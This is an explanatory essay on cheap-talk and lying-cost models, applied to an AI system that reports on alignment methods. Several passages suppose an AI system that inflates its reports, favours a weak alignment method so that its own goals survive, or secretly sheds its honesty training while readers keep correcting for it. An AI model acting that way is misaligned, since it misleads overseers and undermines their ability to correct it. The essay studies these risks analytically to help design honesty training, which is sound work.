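# Lying costs and honesty training: when is advice from an AI system credible?

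## Why unverifiable advice is hard to trust

Strategic communication is the branch of economics that studies advice from an interested party. The adviser knows the facts and the other party makes the decision, but the two would choose differently even if both knew everything. For example, a brokerage analyst may know a company well but work for an employer that earns fees from selling that company's shares. Researchers have begun to apply the same theory to AI systems, which now give people advice that they cannot easily check. Developers can try to make this advice more credible by training the systems to be honest, and researchers can use the economic models to study how much that training helps.

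A laboratory might use an AI system to evaluate a proposed alignment method, meaning a procedure for making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The system runs experiments and reports the method's soundness as a number from 0 (worthless) to 1 (fully sound). The people who read the number cannot redo the work, because it would take them too long or because they cannot follow parts of it, but they still have to decide how heavily to rely on the method.

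The AI system is the sender, and the people it advises are the receiver. The true value t is the method's soundness, from 0 to 1, which only the sender knows. The report m is the number the sender gives for t. The action a is how heavily the receiver relies on the method, on the same scale. The receiver does best when a equals t, since relying on a weak method is dangerous and neglecting a good one is wasteful. The bias b is how far the sender's preferred action exceeds the receiver's. If b = 0.1 and the method's soundness is 0.5, the receiver should rely on it to degree 0.5, but the sender would prefer 0.6. An AI system's preferred action means the one its training has made it act to bring about.

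Bias of this kind has ordinary sources and can arise without anyone intending it. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) mention recommender systems that optimise for engagement, sales assistants that optimise for purchases, and platform assistants whose objectives only partly match the user's welfare. In *The Confidence Game*, which models an AI agent that reports its confidence to a user, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) note that developers commonly tune models on human feedback and that earlier research found manipulative and sycophantic behaviour as a result. The same problem could plausibly arise in the alignment case, though this is an inference. If human graders gave higher marks to encouraging findings, training would give the system a positive b. A system whose goals had already drifted from its developers' might also favour a weak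 method, because it would leave those goals unchanged.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when it takes no effort to send, whether true or false, and nobody can check it. A number reported by an AI system fits, since printing 0.9 takes no more effort than printing 0.4. Hasani Balyani and colleagues add that language models usually advise after seeing the relevant facts and cannot commit to an externally verified rule for reporting them. Experience only partly helps readers judge such advice. In the game that Arghal and colleagues study, the user learns whether the AI agent would have succeeded only if she gives it the task. Similarly, people who shelve an alignment method after a bad report never find out whether it would have worked.

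*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. In its most common version, t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The reader's ideal action is t and the sender's is t + b, where both sides know b. Each side loses the square of the distance between the action a and its own ideal, so the reader's payoff is −(a − t)² and the sender's is −(a − t − b)². The report m appears in neither formula, so it affects payoffs only through the action. The solution is an equilibrium, a pattern of reporting and reading in which neither side can gain by changing only its own behavior.

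Exact reporting is not an equilibrium. Suppose b = 0.1 and readers take every number at face value. A sender with t = 0.5 then gets its ideal action by reporting 0.6, and senders with other true values also add 0.1. Once readers learn to subtract 0.1, the sender at 0.5 reports 0.7. Whatever discount readers apply, senders can add a further 0.1 without penalty, until reports pile up at the top of the scale. The same problem arises with any code that gives each true value its own message, because a sender at t would send the message for t + 0.1. Economists call a pattern separating when senders with different true values send different messages and pooling when they send the same one. Under cheap talk, any positive bias rules out full separation.

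Reputation alone does not make unverifiable advice credible. In the two-round game of Arghal and colleagues, the user revises her opinion of the agent after the first round, yet the agent does not report honestly in any equilibrium. If she believed every report, she would attribute a failure to bad luck on a promising task, so the agent could bluff without risk.

What survives is a report too coarse to be worth falsifying. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender reports, in effect, only which of several ranges contains t. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a corrected one; the theorem stands.)

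With b = 0.1 there are at most two ranges, 0 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 1, which the sender reports as "low" and "high". The reader's best action is the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A sender whose true value is exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 from each, so it is indifferent between the two reports. Senders below 0.3 do better with "low" and senders above 0.3 do better with "high", so no sender gains by switching.

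A cut at any point other than 0.3 is unstable. If the cut is at 0.5, readers respond to the two messages with actions of 0.25 and 0.75. A sender at 0.45, whose ideal action is 0.55, then does better to say "high", because 0.55 is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25. The same is true of every sender above 0.4. Once readers realise that "high" begins at 0.4, they lower their two actions to 0.2 and 0.7, which leads senders down to 0.35 to say "high" as well. The cut keeps falling in this way toward 0.3.

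The lower range is narrower, and this pattern is general. At each cut, the sender's ideal, t + b, must be halfway between the two neighbouring actions, and each action is the midpoint of its own range, so every range is exactly 4b longer than the one below it. An unfavourable report runs against the sender's interest and can therefore be more detailed. In the alignment case, "low" would place the method within a span of 0.3, while "high" would leave it anywhere in a span of 0.7, which gives little support for relying on the method.

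The same rule limits how many ranges can exist. If N ranges each exceed the last by 4b, the extra lengths add up to 2bN(N − 1), which must fit inside a scale of length 1. Two ranges therefore need b below 1/4, three need b below 1/12, and four need b below 1/24. At a bias of 1/4 or more, only one range is possible and the report conveys no information. The table gives the finest possible ranges for several biases. Hasani Balyani and colleagues calculated the rows for 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, and the others follow from the same formulas.

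| Bias b | Most ranges possible | Where the cuts fall | Reader's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.026 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

The last column is calculated from the lengths of the ranges. Acting on the midpoint of a range of length ℓ leaves an average squared error of ℓ²/12, and t falls in that range with probability ℓ, so the total error is the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12. For b = 0.1 this is (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031. A reader with no report would choose 0.5 and have an error of 1/12, about 0.083, while a reader with an exact and credible report would have none. Even a two-word vocabulary removes about 63 per cent of the reader's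 error, and the rest is due to the conflict of interest.

That 0.031 is also a best case. At any bias, the game has an equilibrium in which the sender's reports are noise and the reader ignores them, because neither side gains by changing its behavior alone. Crawford and Sobel showed that, before the sender learns t, both sides expect to do better in the equilibrium with the most ranges, but the rules of the game don't force them to play it.

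The sender's bias also hurts the sender. Its expected loss is the reader's loss plus b², or 0.041 at b = 0.1. It would lose only 0.010 if it could report exactly and be believed. Averaged over all true values, the bias does not raise the reader's action, because a reader who knows b allows for it. A sender that could commit in advance to exact reports would therefore do so, but cheap talk gives it no way to make that commitment credible.

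### A cost of lying

Models of verifiable disclosure are the opposite extreme from cheap talk. In them, a sender can withhold information but cannot make a false claim, and the reader learns everything because they take silence to mean the worst. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum and studies the region between them, where a sender can misreport but bears a cost for it.

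Kartik (2009) keeps the setting of Crawford and Sobel but subtracts a lying cost from the sender's payoff. In the simplest case, the cost is lowest for the literal truth, and each further step away from the truth adds more than the step before. In his quadratic example, the sender's payoff is −(a − t − b)² − k(m − t)², where a is the receiver's action, t is the true value, b is the sender's bias and m is the report. The number k sets the weight of the lying cost relative to the sender's interest in the action. With k = 1 and t = 0.5, a report of 0.6 costs the sender 0.01, 0.7 costs 0.04 and 0.8 costs 0.09. At k = 0, the game is cheap talk again.

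A lying cost also gives the reports a literal meaning, which cheap talk lacks. In the two-range equilibrium above, "low" and "high" could swap meanings, or the sender could say "0.92" for every method above 0.3, and nothing would change so long as the reader understood the code. When the lying cost depends on the distance between m and t, a report of 0.92 is a claim that the soundness is 0.92, and the inflation of the report can be measured as the excess of m over t.

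Kartik names three sources of lying costs. One is a penalty after an audit, as when a tax authority checks returns at random and fines the false ones. Another is the effort of falsifying, as when a manager spends time rearranging the accounts before reporting a higher profit. The third is aversion to lying, which experimenters have found in people even when their messages carry no direct cost. For stock analysts, a lying cost can work against a bias. Their employer's underwriting business pushes their recommendations upward, while pay and future reputation reward accuracy. The more an analyst's pay depends on accuracy, the higher k is.

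Credulous readers can have much the same effect as lying costs. If the reader might take a report at face value, a sender who inflates it by more than b risks pushing that reader past the sender's own ideal. Kartik shows that this risk enters the sender's payoff just as a lying cost would, with k equal to the odds of meeting a credulous reader. The penalty is smallest when the sender reports t + b instead of the true value t, so it limits exaggeration without favouring honesty.

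Kartik's examples are people and firms, so applying his three sources of lying costs to AI systems is an inference. Developers can check some of a system's reports and train against the false ones, which resembles an audit. A system that has to hand over its code and experimental logs along with its number would need to falsify those too if the number were false. Training might also produce something like an aversion to lying, a tendency to report accurately whether or not anyone is checking.

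### What honesty training might leave behind

Honesty training is any training that rewards a model for truthful reports or penalises false ones. Methods vary, and *Split Personality Training*, *Split Personality Training* (2026)

 being the paper that introduced it, is a recent one that confines the honest reporter to a removable add-on, switched off while the model writes its main answer. The same paper describes work at OpenAI that trains a model to write a confession after its answer, with a reward for honesty that does not depend on how well the answer scored. Such methods aim at a specific failure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates dishonesty, in which a system asserts something contrary to what it internally "believes", from incompetence, in which it never formed an accurate assessment. The economic models concern only dishonesty,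 since they assume that the sender knows t, and a system that had misjudged the alignment method would mislead its readers however high its k. Rewards and penalties also fall during training, whereas the report that matters comes later, when perhaps nobody is scoring it. Whatever restrains the sender at that point has to be something that training left in the system.

There are four views of what honesty training does to an AI system, and each leads to a different model. On the first view, training instils a lying cost like Kartik's, so the system exaggerates by an amount its readers can largely work out and subtract. On the second, trainers penalise only the lies they detect, so training adds no lying cost to claims that nobody checks. On the third, honesty is a disposition that a given system has or lacks, and readers cannot observe it directly. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models such an AI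 as either fully aligned with its designer or exactly opposed. On the fourth, a system trained not to make false statements can still mislead with true ones, and *Truth and Deception* (2026) models this by giving lying and deceiving separate costs.

These views differ on two questions. The first is whether language models, when exaggeration is rewarded, inflate by a steady margin or jump to the top of the scale, and whether they treat checkable claims differently from uncheckable ones. The second is whether a reader who expects inflation can correct for it. A reader can recover the truth by subtracting a known margin, but no correction helps if the system gives sound and unsound methods the same high mark.

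## View one: honesty training is a cost of lying, so inflated reports can be read back

On the first view, honesty training only has to make an AI system willing to give up more of what it otherwise pursues to avoid a large misstatement than to avoid a small one. The training need not make the system truthful or give it its developers' goals.

Two models explain how readers could recover the truth from inflated reports. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) found that inflated reports can reveal senders' true values completely when those values have no upper limit. Kartik (2009) kept the values between 0 and 1 and found that reports about the highest values always lose detail, though the loss is small when lying is costly enough. Applying either model to a trained AI system is an inference.

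### How training could create a lying cost

Kartik points out that a fixed chance of detection would produce the accelerating cost in his model if penalties grew at the same accelerating rate with the size of the misreport. Developers could arrange this in training by redoing one in ten of the system's evaluations, chosen at random, and penalising the errors they find by 10(m − t)², in the same units as the reward that biased the system. The expected penalty on any report would then be (m − t)², which is Kartik's lying cost with k = 1.

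The view also requires the cost of lying to persist when no penalty will follow. The argument for this is that if a system cannot predict which evaluations developers will redo, it does best in training by limiting its exaggeration in every report. It would then learn a general reluctance to stray far from the truth, which would carry over to evaluations that nobody will redo. The argument is weaker if the system can recognise the kinds of evaluation that developers never redo. It does not require the system to feel anything about lying, because k only describes how the system trades accuracy against influence in its behaviour.

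Some economists already treat training as a way to give a model particular preferences. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* fits standard utility functions to the choices that language models make in the games economists use in experiments with people. It then uses those functions to generate examples for fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. The aim is to teach the model to choose its actions systematically, based on incentives, beliefs, roles and payoffs. Some of the functions include moral terms, such as aversion to guilt or to unequal outcomes. A cost of lying could be another such term, though that too is an inference.

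### Where the inflation settles

Suppose that an AI system has evaluated an alignment method with a true value of 0.5, that b = 0.1 and k = 1, and that the scale has no ends. If readers take every report at face value, the system can get its ideal action of 0.6 by reporting 0.6, at a lying cost of 0.01. It does better to report 0.55. The action is then 0.05 below the system's ideal and the report is 0.05 above the truth. Each gap reduces its payoff by 0.0025, for a total loss of 0.005.

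Readers who compare reports with the facts will learn to subtract 0.05. The system's best inflation is then 0.075, and when readers subtract that, it rises to 0.0875. Under cheap talk this adjustment never ends, because each extra 0.1 of exaggeration carries no penalty. With k = 1, each step is half as long as the one before, and the inflation approaches 0.1. More generally, if readers subtract s, the sender's best inflation is (s + b)/(1 + k), which equals s when s = b/k. *Truth and Deception* has a related model, with a lying cost and no ceiling on reports, in which repeated adjustment also converges, whether readers begin by believing every report or by ignoring them all.

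The equilibrium report is therefore m = t + b/k. The table shows why the system in the example keeps sending this report once readers subtract 0.1 from it.

| Report when t = 0.5 | Reader's action | Sender's loss from the action | Lying cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 | 0.025 |
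| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The reader is not fooled, because they respond to a report of 0.6 with the correct action, 0.5. *Truth and Deception* argues more generally that a predictable bias cannot deceive a rational reader.

The sender gains nothing from exaggerating, but it would do worse if it stopped. If it reported the truth, readers would still subtract 0.1 and treat the method as a 0.4, which would double the sender's loss to 0.04. Readers who expected the same inflation from a truthful AI system would undervalue every method it evaluated by 0.1.

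The sender's total loss of 0.02 has two equal parts. One is b², the loss from the conflict of interest, which the sender would bear even if readers could see t for themselves. The other is the lying cost, k(b/k)², or b²/k. The lying cost is wasted, because the reader ends up with the same information that a truthful report would have given. Kartik compares it to Michael Spence's account of education, in which workers pay for schooling that doesn't make them more productive, because without it employers would think them less able. For an AI system, the waste would be the penalties it keeps incurring on checked reports.

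The sender inflates more and wastes more as the lying cost shrinks. If k falls from 1 to 0.1 in this example, inflation rises from 0.1 to 1 and the waste rises from 0.01 to 0.1. The reader can subtract 1 as easily as 0.1, so the sender bears the whole loss. *Truth and Deception* finds that inflation and waste both grow without limit as the lying cost approaches zero, and suggests that a sender in that position would probably refuse to report at all if it could.

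### The slope of the report function

The argument so far assumed that senders add the same amount at every true value. The general derivation assumes only that senders with different true values send different reports, and that the reader knows which report goes with which value. Let m(t) be the report of a sender whose true value is t. This sender can pass itself off as one with true value s by reporting m(s), and the reader will then choose a = s. The sender's payoff is

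−(s − t − b)² − k(m(s) − t)².

In equilibrium no sender wants to pass for another, so this payoff must be highest at s = t. Moving s slightly above t brings the action closer to the sender's ideal, which is worth 2b per unit of s. It also raises the report, by the slope m′(t) per unit of s, and adds 2k(m(t) − t)m′(t) to the lying cost. The gain and the cost must balance, so

m′(t) = b / (k(m(t) − t)).

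Truthful reporting cannot satisfy this equation, because the denominator is zero when m(t) = t. The first small step away from the truth adds almost nothing to the lying cost, while the gain from it is always 2b. Senders therefore exaggerate until the added lying cost of going further offsets the gain. This result depends on the shape of the cost, and a fixed cost for even the smallest misstatement could keep a sender truthful.

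Where inflation is small, reports must climb steeply to keep senders from imitating those just above them. Where inflation equals b/k, the slope is 1 and inflation stays constant, so the constant margin from the worked example solves the equation.

When the scale has a floor at 0, readers cannot mistake a sender at 0 for anything worse, so it has no reason to exaggerate and reports 0. Kartik and colleagues note that inflation could start at other levels, but like most economists who study signalling, they start it at 0, so that the lowest sender wastes nothing. Inflation then rises toward b/k as the true value increases. With b = 0.1 and k = 1, it reaches 0.05 at a true value of about 0.02, 0.09 at 0.14, and 0.099 at 0.36.

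Kartik's solution for this case can be rearranged into a rule for reading reports:

t = m − (b/k)(1 − e^(−km/b)).

By this rule, a report of 0.1 means a true value of 0.037, a report of 0.3 means 0.205, and a report of 0.6 means 0.5. Except for the lowest reports, the rule amounts to subtracting b/k. The reader needs to know only this ratio, not the system's bias b or its cost of lying k separately.

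### What the ceiling does

Some quantities have no natural upper limit. Kartik and colleagues mention share prices and students' ability, and an AI system might forecast a company's revenue. In their model, reports of such quantities can reveal every true value at any k above zero. But a probability or a soundness score cannot exceed 1, and Kartik proved that with such a limit, reports cannot reveal every true value, however large k is.

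Each sender distinguishes itself from those with lower true values by reporting a higher number than they do, so reports reach the top of the scale before true values do. With b = 0.1 and k = 1, the report reaches 1 when the true value is 0.9. Senders with true values above 0.9 can't report anything higher, so they must all report 1.

Some senders below 0.9 then report 1 as well. If only those above 0.9 reported 1, readers would respond to a 1 with an action of 0.95. A sender at 0.89 could report 0.99 and get an action of 0.89, for a total loss of 0.02. Reporting 1 instead would make its lie slightly bigger but bring the action much closer to its ideal of 0.99, reducing its loss to about 0.014. As lower senders join the group reporting 1, readers respond to a 1 with a lower action and each newcomer must tell a bigger lie. The group stops growing when the next sender is indifferent between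 joining and staying out.

Let x be the length of the group's range, so that the lowest sender in it has a true value of 1 − x. By reporting 1, this sender tells a lie of size x and gets an action x/2 above its true value. If it stays out, it loses b² + b²/k as before. (The effect of the floor is negligible this high on the scale.) It is indifferent when

(x/2 − b)² + kx² = b² + b²/k.

For b = 0.1 and k = 1 this becomes 1.25x² − 0.1x − 0.01 = 0, which gives x = 0.138. Every sender with a true value above 0.862 therefore reports 1, and the reader responds with 0.931, the midpoint between 0.862 and 1. The sender at 0.862 can report 0.962 and lose 0.01 from the action and 0.01 from the lie. If it reports 1, it loses only about 0.001 from the action but 0.019 from the lie, so its total loss is again 0.02.

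No sender reports a number between 0.962 and 1. Readers could take such a report to come from a sender at 0.862, in which case no sender would gain from sending it. Other equilibria may exist if readers interpret unexpected reports differently. Kartik excludes these equilibria with a condition, adapted from work by Bernheim and Severinov, that limits what readers may conclude from unexpected reports.

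In this example, a perfect score means the same thing whether the comment attached to it is glowing or dull. Kartik's model lets the sender add a comment to its number at no lying cost, as a company might add an explanation to its earnings, and among senders with the same number the comment is cheap talk. As in the Crawford and Sobel model, two comments could divide such a group only if the upper part were longer than the lower part by 4b, or 0.4, and the whole group here is only 0.138 long. A group longer than 0.4 could in principle be divided, so comments may carry some information when lying costs are low.

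One remedy would be to extend the scale beyond the highest possible true value. Kartik notes that full separation can return, if k is large enough, when the top sender's claim with the lowest lying cost is below the top of the scale. In this example, extending the scale to 1.1 would be enough, because no sender inflates by more than 0.1. Readers would have to read a report of 1.05 as a soundness of 0.95.

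### What each side gains

The reader makes no error for true values below 0.862. Above that, the reader acts on the midpoint of a range of length 0.138, so the expected squared error over the whole scale is 0.138³/12, or about 0.0002. The best cheap-talk equilibrium at the same bias has an expected squared error of 0.031, about 140 times as large. Since the bias is the same in both cases, the improvement comes entirely from the lying cost.

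The sender gains as well. Averaged over all true values, it loses 0.019 (about 0.010 from the reader's actions and about 0.009 from its own lies), compared with 0.041 under cheap talk. *Truth and Deception* reports a similar effect in its model, in which senders often prefer a higher lying cost because it reduces their costly exaggeration. An AI system that wanted influence would therefore have some reason to accept honesty training, provided its readers knew about the training. It would have a stronger reason to shed the lying cost in secret. If readers went on subtracting 0.1, a system without the lying cost could report 0.7 for a method worth 0.5 and get the action it wanted.

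The lying cost also affects whether people should leave the decision to the adviser. An earlier article by Wouter Dessein compared cheap talk with delegation, in which the receiver lets the sender choose the action. A sender with a bias of 0.1 would choose t + 0.1, so the receiver would lose 0.01. The receiver loses 0.031 under cheap talk, so without a lying cost it would do better to delegate. With k = 1, the receiver loses only 0.0002 by asking for a report and deciding for itself, so delegation is worse. Kartik shows that once k is high enough, communication is better than delegation at every level of bias.

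If this carries over to AI systems, a laboratory that has given its system a lying cost has good reason to leave the final decision to humans. The opposite advice, to let a system without a lying cost make the decision, is less safe than it looks because it assumes that the system's preferred action is always exactly 0.1 too high. A laboratory that is unsure of its system's goals cannot count on that.

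### The reports a reader would see

Suppose a system with b = 0.1 and k = 1 evaluates many methods whose soundness is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The table shows the distribution of its reports, calculated from the equilibrium above.

| Report | Share of all reports | True values behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 3.7% | 0 to 0.037 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 16.8% | 0.037 to 0.205 |
| 0.3 to 0.962 | 65.7% | 0.205 to 0.862 |
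| Between 0.962 and 1 | none | none |
| Exactly 1 | 13.8% | 0.862 to 1 |

The average reported score is 0.59, while the average soundness is 0.50. Through the middle of the scale, scores exceed soundness by almost exactly 0.1. A tenth of the methods have a soundness below 0.1, but fewer than one in 25 get a score that low. About one method in seven gets a perfect score.

A real system would also make honest mistakes, which would blur the pattern, probably enough to hide the narrow gap below 1. The distribution alone can't show that the scores are inflated, since a batch of unusually good methods would also produce many high scores. To test the view, somebody has to establish the true soundness of some of the methods and plot the reports against it. The view predicts a line with a slope of about 1 that runs b/k above the truth and flattens at the top. It also predicts that the excess will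 double if the system's bias doubles while the lying cost stays the same.

Away from the ends of the scale, readers can compare reports without correcting them, because every report is too high by the same amount. If one method is reported at 0.8 and another at 0.7, a reader who doesn't know b or k can still tell that the first is better by 0.1.

The reports cannot be used to rank methods that score 1, which are the ones a laboratory would most want to compare. The average error of 0.0002 does not reveal this problem. Suppose the laboratory will rely on a method only if its soundness is at least 0.95. Only about 36 per cent of the methods that score 1 meet that standard, and the laboratory cannot tell from the reports which ones do. It would have to check every method that scores 1 itself, although the reports would have cut the number of methods to check by more than four-fifths.

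In its research on honesty training, the AI developer Anthropic counts a statement as a lie if the model making it believes it is false. By that definition nearly every report in the table is a lie, since the system knows t and reports something higher, and the system would score poorly on a test that counts lies. Its readers nevertheless learn almost everything it knows. One model could therefore lie more often than another and still reveal more through its reports.

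### The precedent of brokerage analysts

Stock analysts are the main human precedent for this pattern. Kartik cites studies finding that analysts inflate their recommendations of a company's shares when their employer has an underwriting relationship with the company. Kartik and colleagues add, from the finance literature, that analysts may also want to increase the commissions their firm's traders earn and to please a company's managers, who control access to information about it.

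Cheap talk does not explain the inflation well, because its messages have no literal meaning that a recommendation could exceed. A lying cost gives messages a literal meaning, and the analyst's conflict of interest then pushes recommendations above it. Kartik and colleagues also mention academic advisers who inflate grades and write overly positive letters of recommendation.

Reports can be inflated for other reasons. Kartik and colleagues discuss a model by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken in which some analysts are biased and investors cannot tell which ones. The model has no lying costs, but the biased analysts tend to recommend shares more warmly than the unbiased ones. The model explains this difference but implies that recommendations are accurate on average. Kartik and colleagues argue that their own model also explains why the average recommendation is too optimistic.

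Analysts' ratings run high, as the model predicts. It is less clear whether readers correct for this, because investors respond differently to the same recommendation. Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar interpret these differences as a sign that some investors are more sophisticated than others, and Kartik and colleagues suggest that some believe what they hear. Inflated ratings deceive those investors, even though others see through them.

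Investors can also compare an analyst's old recommendations with what the shares did afterwards, and so learn how much the recommendations are usually inflated. A laboratory has no such record for alignment methods that it cannot test or has never used. It would have to measure the inflation in the system's reports on methods whose soundness it can establish independently, and then assume that the system exaggerates by the same amount about the rest.

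## How large a lying cost must be for a given conflict of interest

The worked example set the lying cost k at 1, so a misreport of 0.1 was as bad for the sender as an action 0.1 away from its ideal. Honesty training may produce a k below 1, and an AI system's bias b may be larger than 0.1. How much readers learn depends mainly on the ratio of k to b, so a conflict of interest twice as large needs a lying cost roughly twice as large.

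### The ratio of lying cost to bias

The rule for reading reports, t = m − (b/k)(1 − e^(−km/b)), gives the true value behind each report. No report can exceed 1, so setting m = 1 gives the highest true value that a sender could reveal exactly:

upper limit = 1 − (b/k)(1 − e^(−k/b)).

Kartik derives this limit and notes that it rises with k/b, from near 0 when the ratio is very small to near 1 when it is very large. The limit is 0.37 at a ratio of 1, 0.63 at 2.5, 0.80 at 5, 0.90 at 10 and 0.99 at 100.

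Readers learn somewhat less than the limit allows, because senders just below it gain by joining the group that reports 1. The size of that group depends on k as well as on the ratio, but only modestly once k is 1/4 or more. At a ratio of 10, the indifference condition gives a group of 10 per cent for k = 0.25, 13.8 per cent for k = 1 and 15 per cent for k = 4, and the share never exceeds about 16 per cent, however large k is. As a rule of thumb, for ratios of about 5 or more, the group's share of the scale is between 1 and 1.6 times b/k.

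A laboratory that wanted at most 5 per cent of its methods to share the top score would therefore need a lying cost between 20 and 32 times the bias. With b = 0.1, it would need a cost of about 30 times the bias, or k = 3. The expected squared error is proportional to the cube of the share of methods with the top score, so halving that share cuts the error to an eighth.

A larger k is not always better for the reader, however. In *Truth and Deception*, senders face a cost for misleading the reader as well as a lying cost, and they report in an imperfect language, such as the grades and job titles that represent a person's abilities on a résumé. A higher lying cost there reduces inflation, but it also ties the sender to the literal measure, including its errors, so the reader's estimate becomes less precise. Something similar could happen in the alignment case, though this is an inference.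 If training heavily penalised any departure from the score on a standard set of tests, a system that knew the tests had overrated a method would still have reason to report the score.

### Large conflicts

When the bias b is 1/4 or more, cheap talk conveys nothing. Kartik proves that at such biases a lying cost k makes reports informative exactly when k exceeds b − 1/4.

The sender at 0 determines this threshold. Suppose every sender reports 1, whatever its true value, so the reader learns nothing and chooses 0.5. The sender at 0 tells the biggest lie, at a lying cost of k, and loses a further (0.5 − b)² because the reader's choice differs from its ideal, b. If it told the truth, the reader would choose 0 and the sender would lose b². It therefore reports 1 only if (0.5 − b)² + k ≤ b², which simplifies to k ≤ b − 1/4. If k is larger, the sender at 0 prefers to admit that its method is worthless,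 and senders slightly above 0 also separate.

When b = 0.5, the sender always wants an action half the scale's length above the reader's best action. At k = 0.25 the reader learns nothing. Solving the same conditions at higher lying costs shows that the reader learns the exact value of the bottom 16 per cent of methods at k = 0.5, 39 per cent at k = 1 and 84 per cent at k = 5. All methods above the cut-off get a perfect score.

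A modest lying cost exposes the worst methods first, because their senders would have to tell the biggest lies. That would help a laboratory screen out worthless methods but would be of little use for choosing among decent ones.

A system that wanted full reliance on its method whatever the method was worth would have a bias of at least 1, because it would want an action of 1 even when the method was worth 0. Readers would then learn nothing unless k were above 0.75. An AI system that favoured a weak method because it would preserve the system's own goals might be in this position. Comments attached to the scores could not help, because every sender in the top group would choose whichever comment led to the highest action.

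### Higher stakes

Since k is relative to the sender's interest in the action, it falls when the stakes rise. If that interest is multiplied by S while the sender's dislike of misreporting stays the same, the payoff becomes

−S(a − t − b)² − k(m − t)².

Dividing the sender's payoff by S doesn't change the sender's choices, and it gives the original payoff with k/S in place of k. So a system that behaves as if k = 1 when it evaluates a minor tool would behave as if k = 0.25 when four times as much depended on the result.

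The table comes from solving Kartik's equilibrium conditions for b = 0.1, starting from k = 1. Kartik does not work through changes in stakes himself.

| Stakes S | Effective k | True values the reader learns exactly | Share of senders reporting 1 | Reader's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | below 0.862 | 14% | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.5 | below 0.758 | 24% | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 0.25 | below 0.622 | 38% | 0.0045 |
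| 10 | 0.1 | below 0.324 | 68% | 0.013 |
| 134 or more | 0.0075 or less | none | 100% | 0.031 |

Up to about S = 4.5, readers can't distinguish among the senders that report 1. Beyond that point, these senders span a range longer than 0.4, so comments can divide them. At S = 10 they split into two ranges, as in cheap talk. Senders between 0.324 and 0.462 report 1 with a lukewarm comment, and readers respond with an action of 0.393. Senders above 0.462 report 1 with a glowing comment, and readers respond with an action of 0.731. The sender at 0.462 is indifferent between the two comments because its ideal action, 0.562, is halfway between the two responses. The upper range is longer than the lower by exactly 0.4.

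By S = 134, the lying cost no longer affects what the reader learns. Even the sender at 0 prefers to report 1 with the lukewarm comment, so every report is 1 and the numbers carry no information. The reader learns only from the comments, which divide the scale at 0.3, just as "low" and "high" did when messages cost nothing.

With a larger bias, the information disappears at lower stakes. A sender with b = 0.5 and k = 1 reveals the bottom 39 per cent of true values at ordinary stakes. At four times the stakes, its effective k is 0.25, which equals b − 1/4, and the reader learns nothing.

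These results make it risky to measure a system's inflation on small, checkable evaluations and apply the same correction to important ones. Suppose readers have learned to subtract 0.1 and still do so at S = 4. The system's best inflation is then (0.1 + 0.1)/(1 + 0.25), or 0.16, so readers overrate every method below the ceiling by 0.06. At S = 10 the overrating is about 0.08. It cannot exceed b, since the system gains nothing by pushing the action past its ideal. But a laboratory that checked only low-stakes reports would not anticipate the overrating.

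This all assumes that the dislike of misreporting stays fixed. Developers might be able to keep k from falling by making training penalties larger on tasks where more depends on the answer. An AI system's behaviour also might not respond to stakes in this way at all. If training rewarded it equally for a favourable reception of every report, whatever the stakes, S would always be 1.

### The shape of the cost

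Kartik describes his assumption of an accelerating lying cost as substantive. A short calculation from the payoffs shows that cost functions of other shapes give different answers.

Suppose the reader believes every report, so the action equals m, and the sender inflates its report by x. The sender loses (x − b)² from the action, plus the cost of the lie. It tells the exact truth if no positive x reduces this total.

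With a quadratic cost, kx², the best inflation is b/(1 + k), which is above zero for every finite k. At b = 0.1, even k = 10 leaves an inflation of 0.009.

With a proportional cost, k|m − t|, each unit of exaggeration adds k to the lying cost. Starting from the truth, a small exaggeration raises the sender's payoff from the action at a rate of 2b, and this rate falls as the exaggeration grows. The sender therefore reports the exact truth when k is at least 2b, or 0.2 in the running example, and otherwise inflates the report by b − k/2.

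If every lie has the same fixed cost F, whatever its size, a sender that lies does best to lie by enough to reach its ideal. This gains the sender b², so it tells the truth when F is at least b², which is 0.01 in the example.

When either of the last two conditions holds, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reports truthfully over the whole scale and the reader believes the reports. Nobody exaggerates, so reports don't bunch at the top. Under a quadratic cost with k = 1, the top 14 per cent of methods are indistinguishable, even though the penalties are similar. A lie of 0.1 costs 0.01 under that quadratic cost, 0.02 under the smallest sufficient proportional cost, and 0.01 under the smallest sufficient fixed cost.

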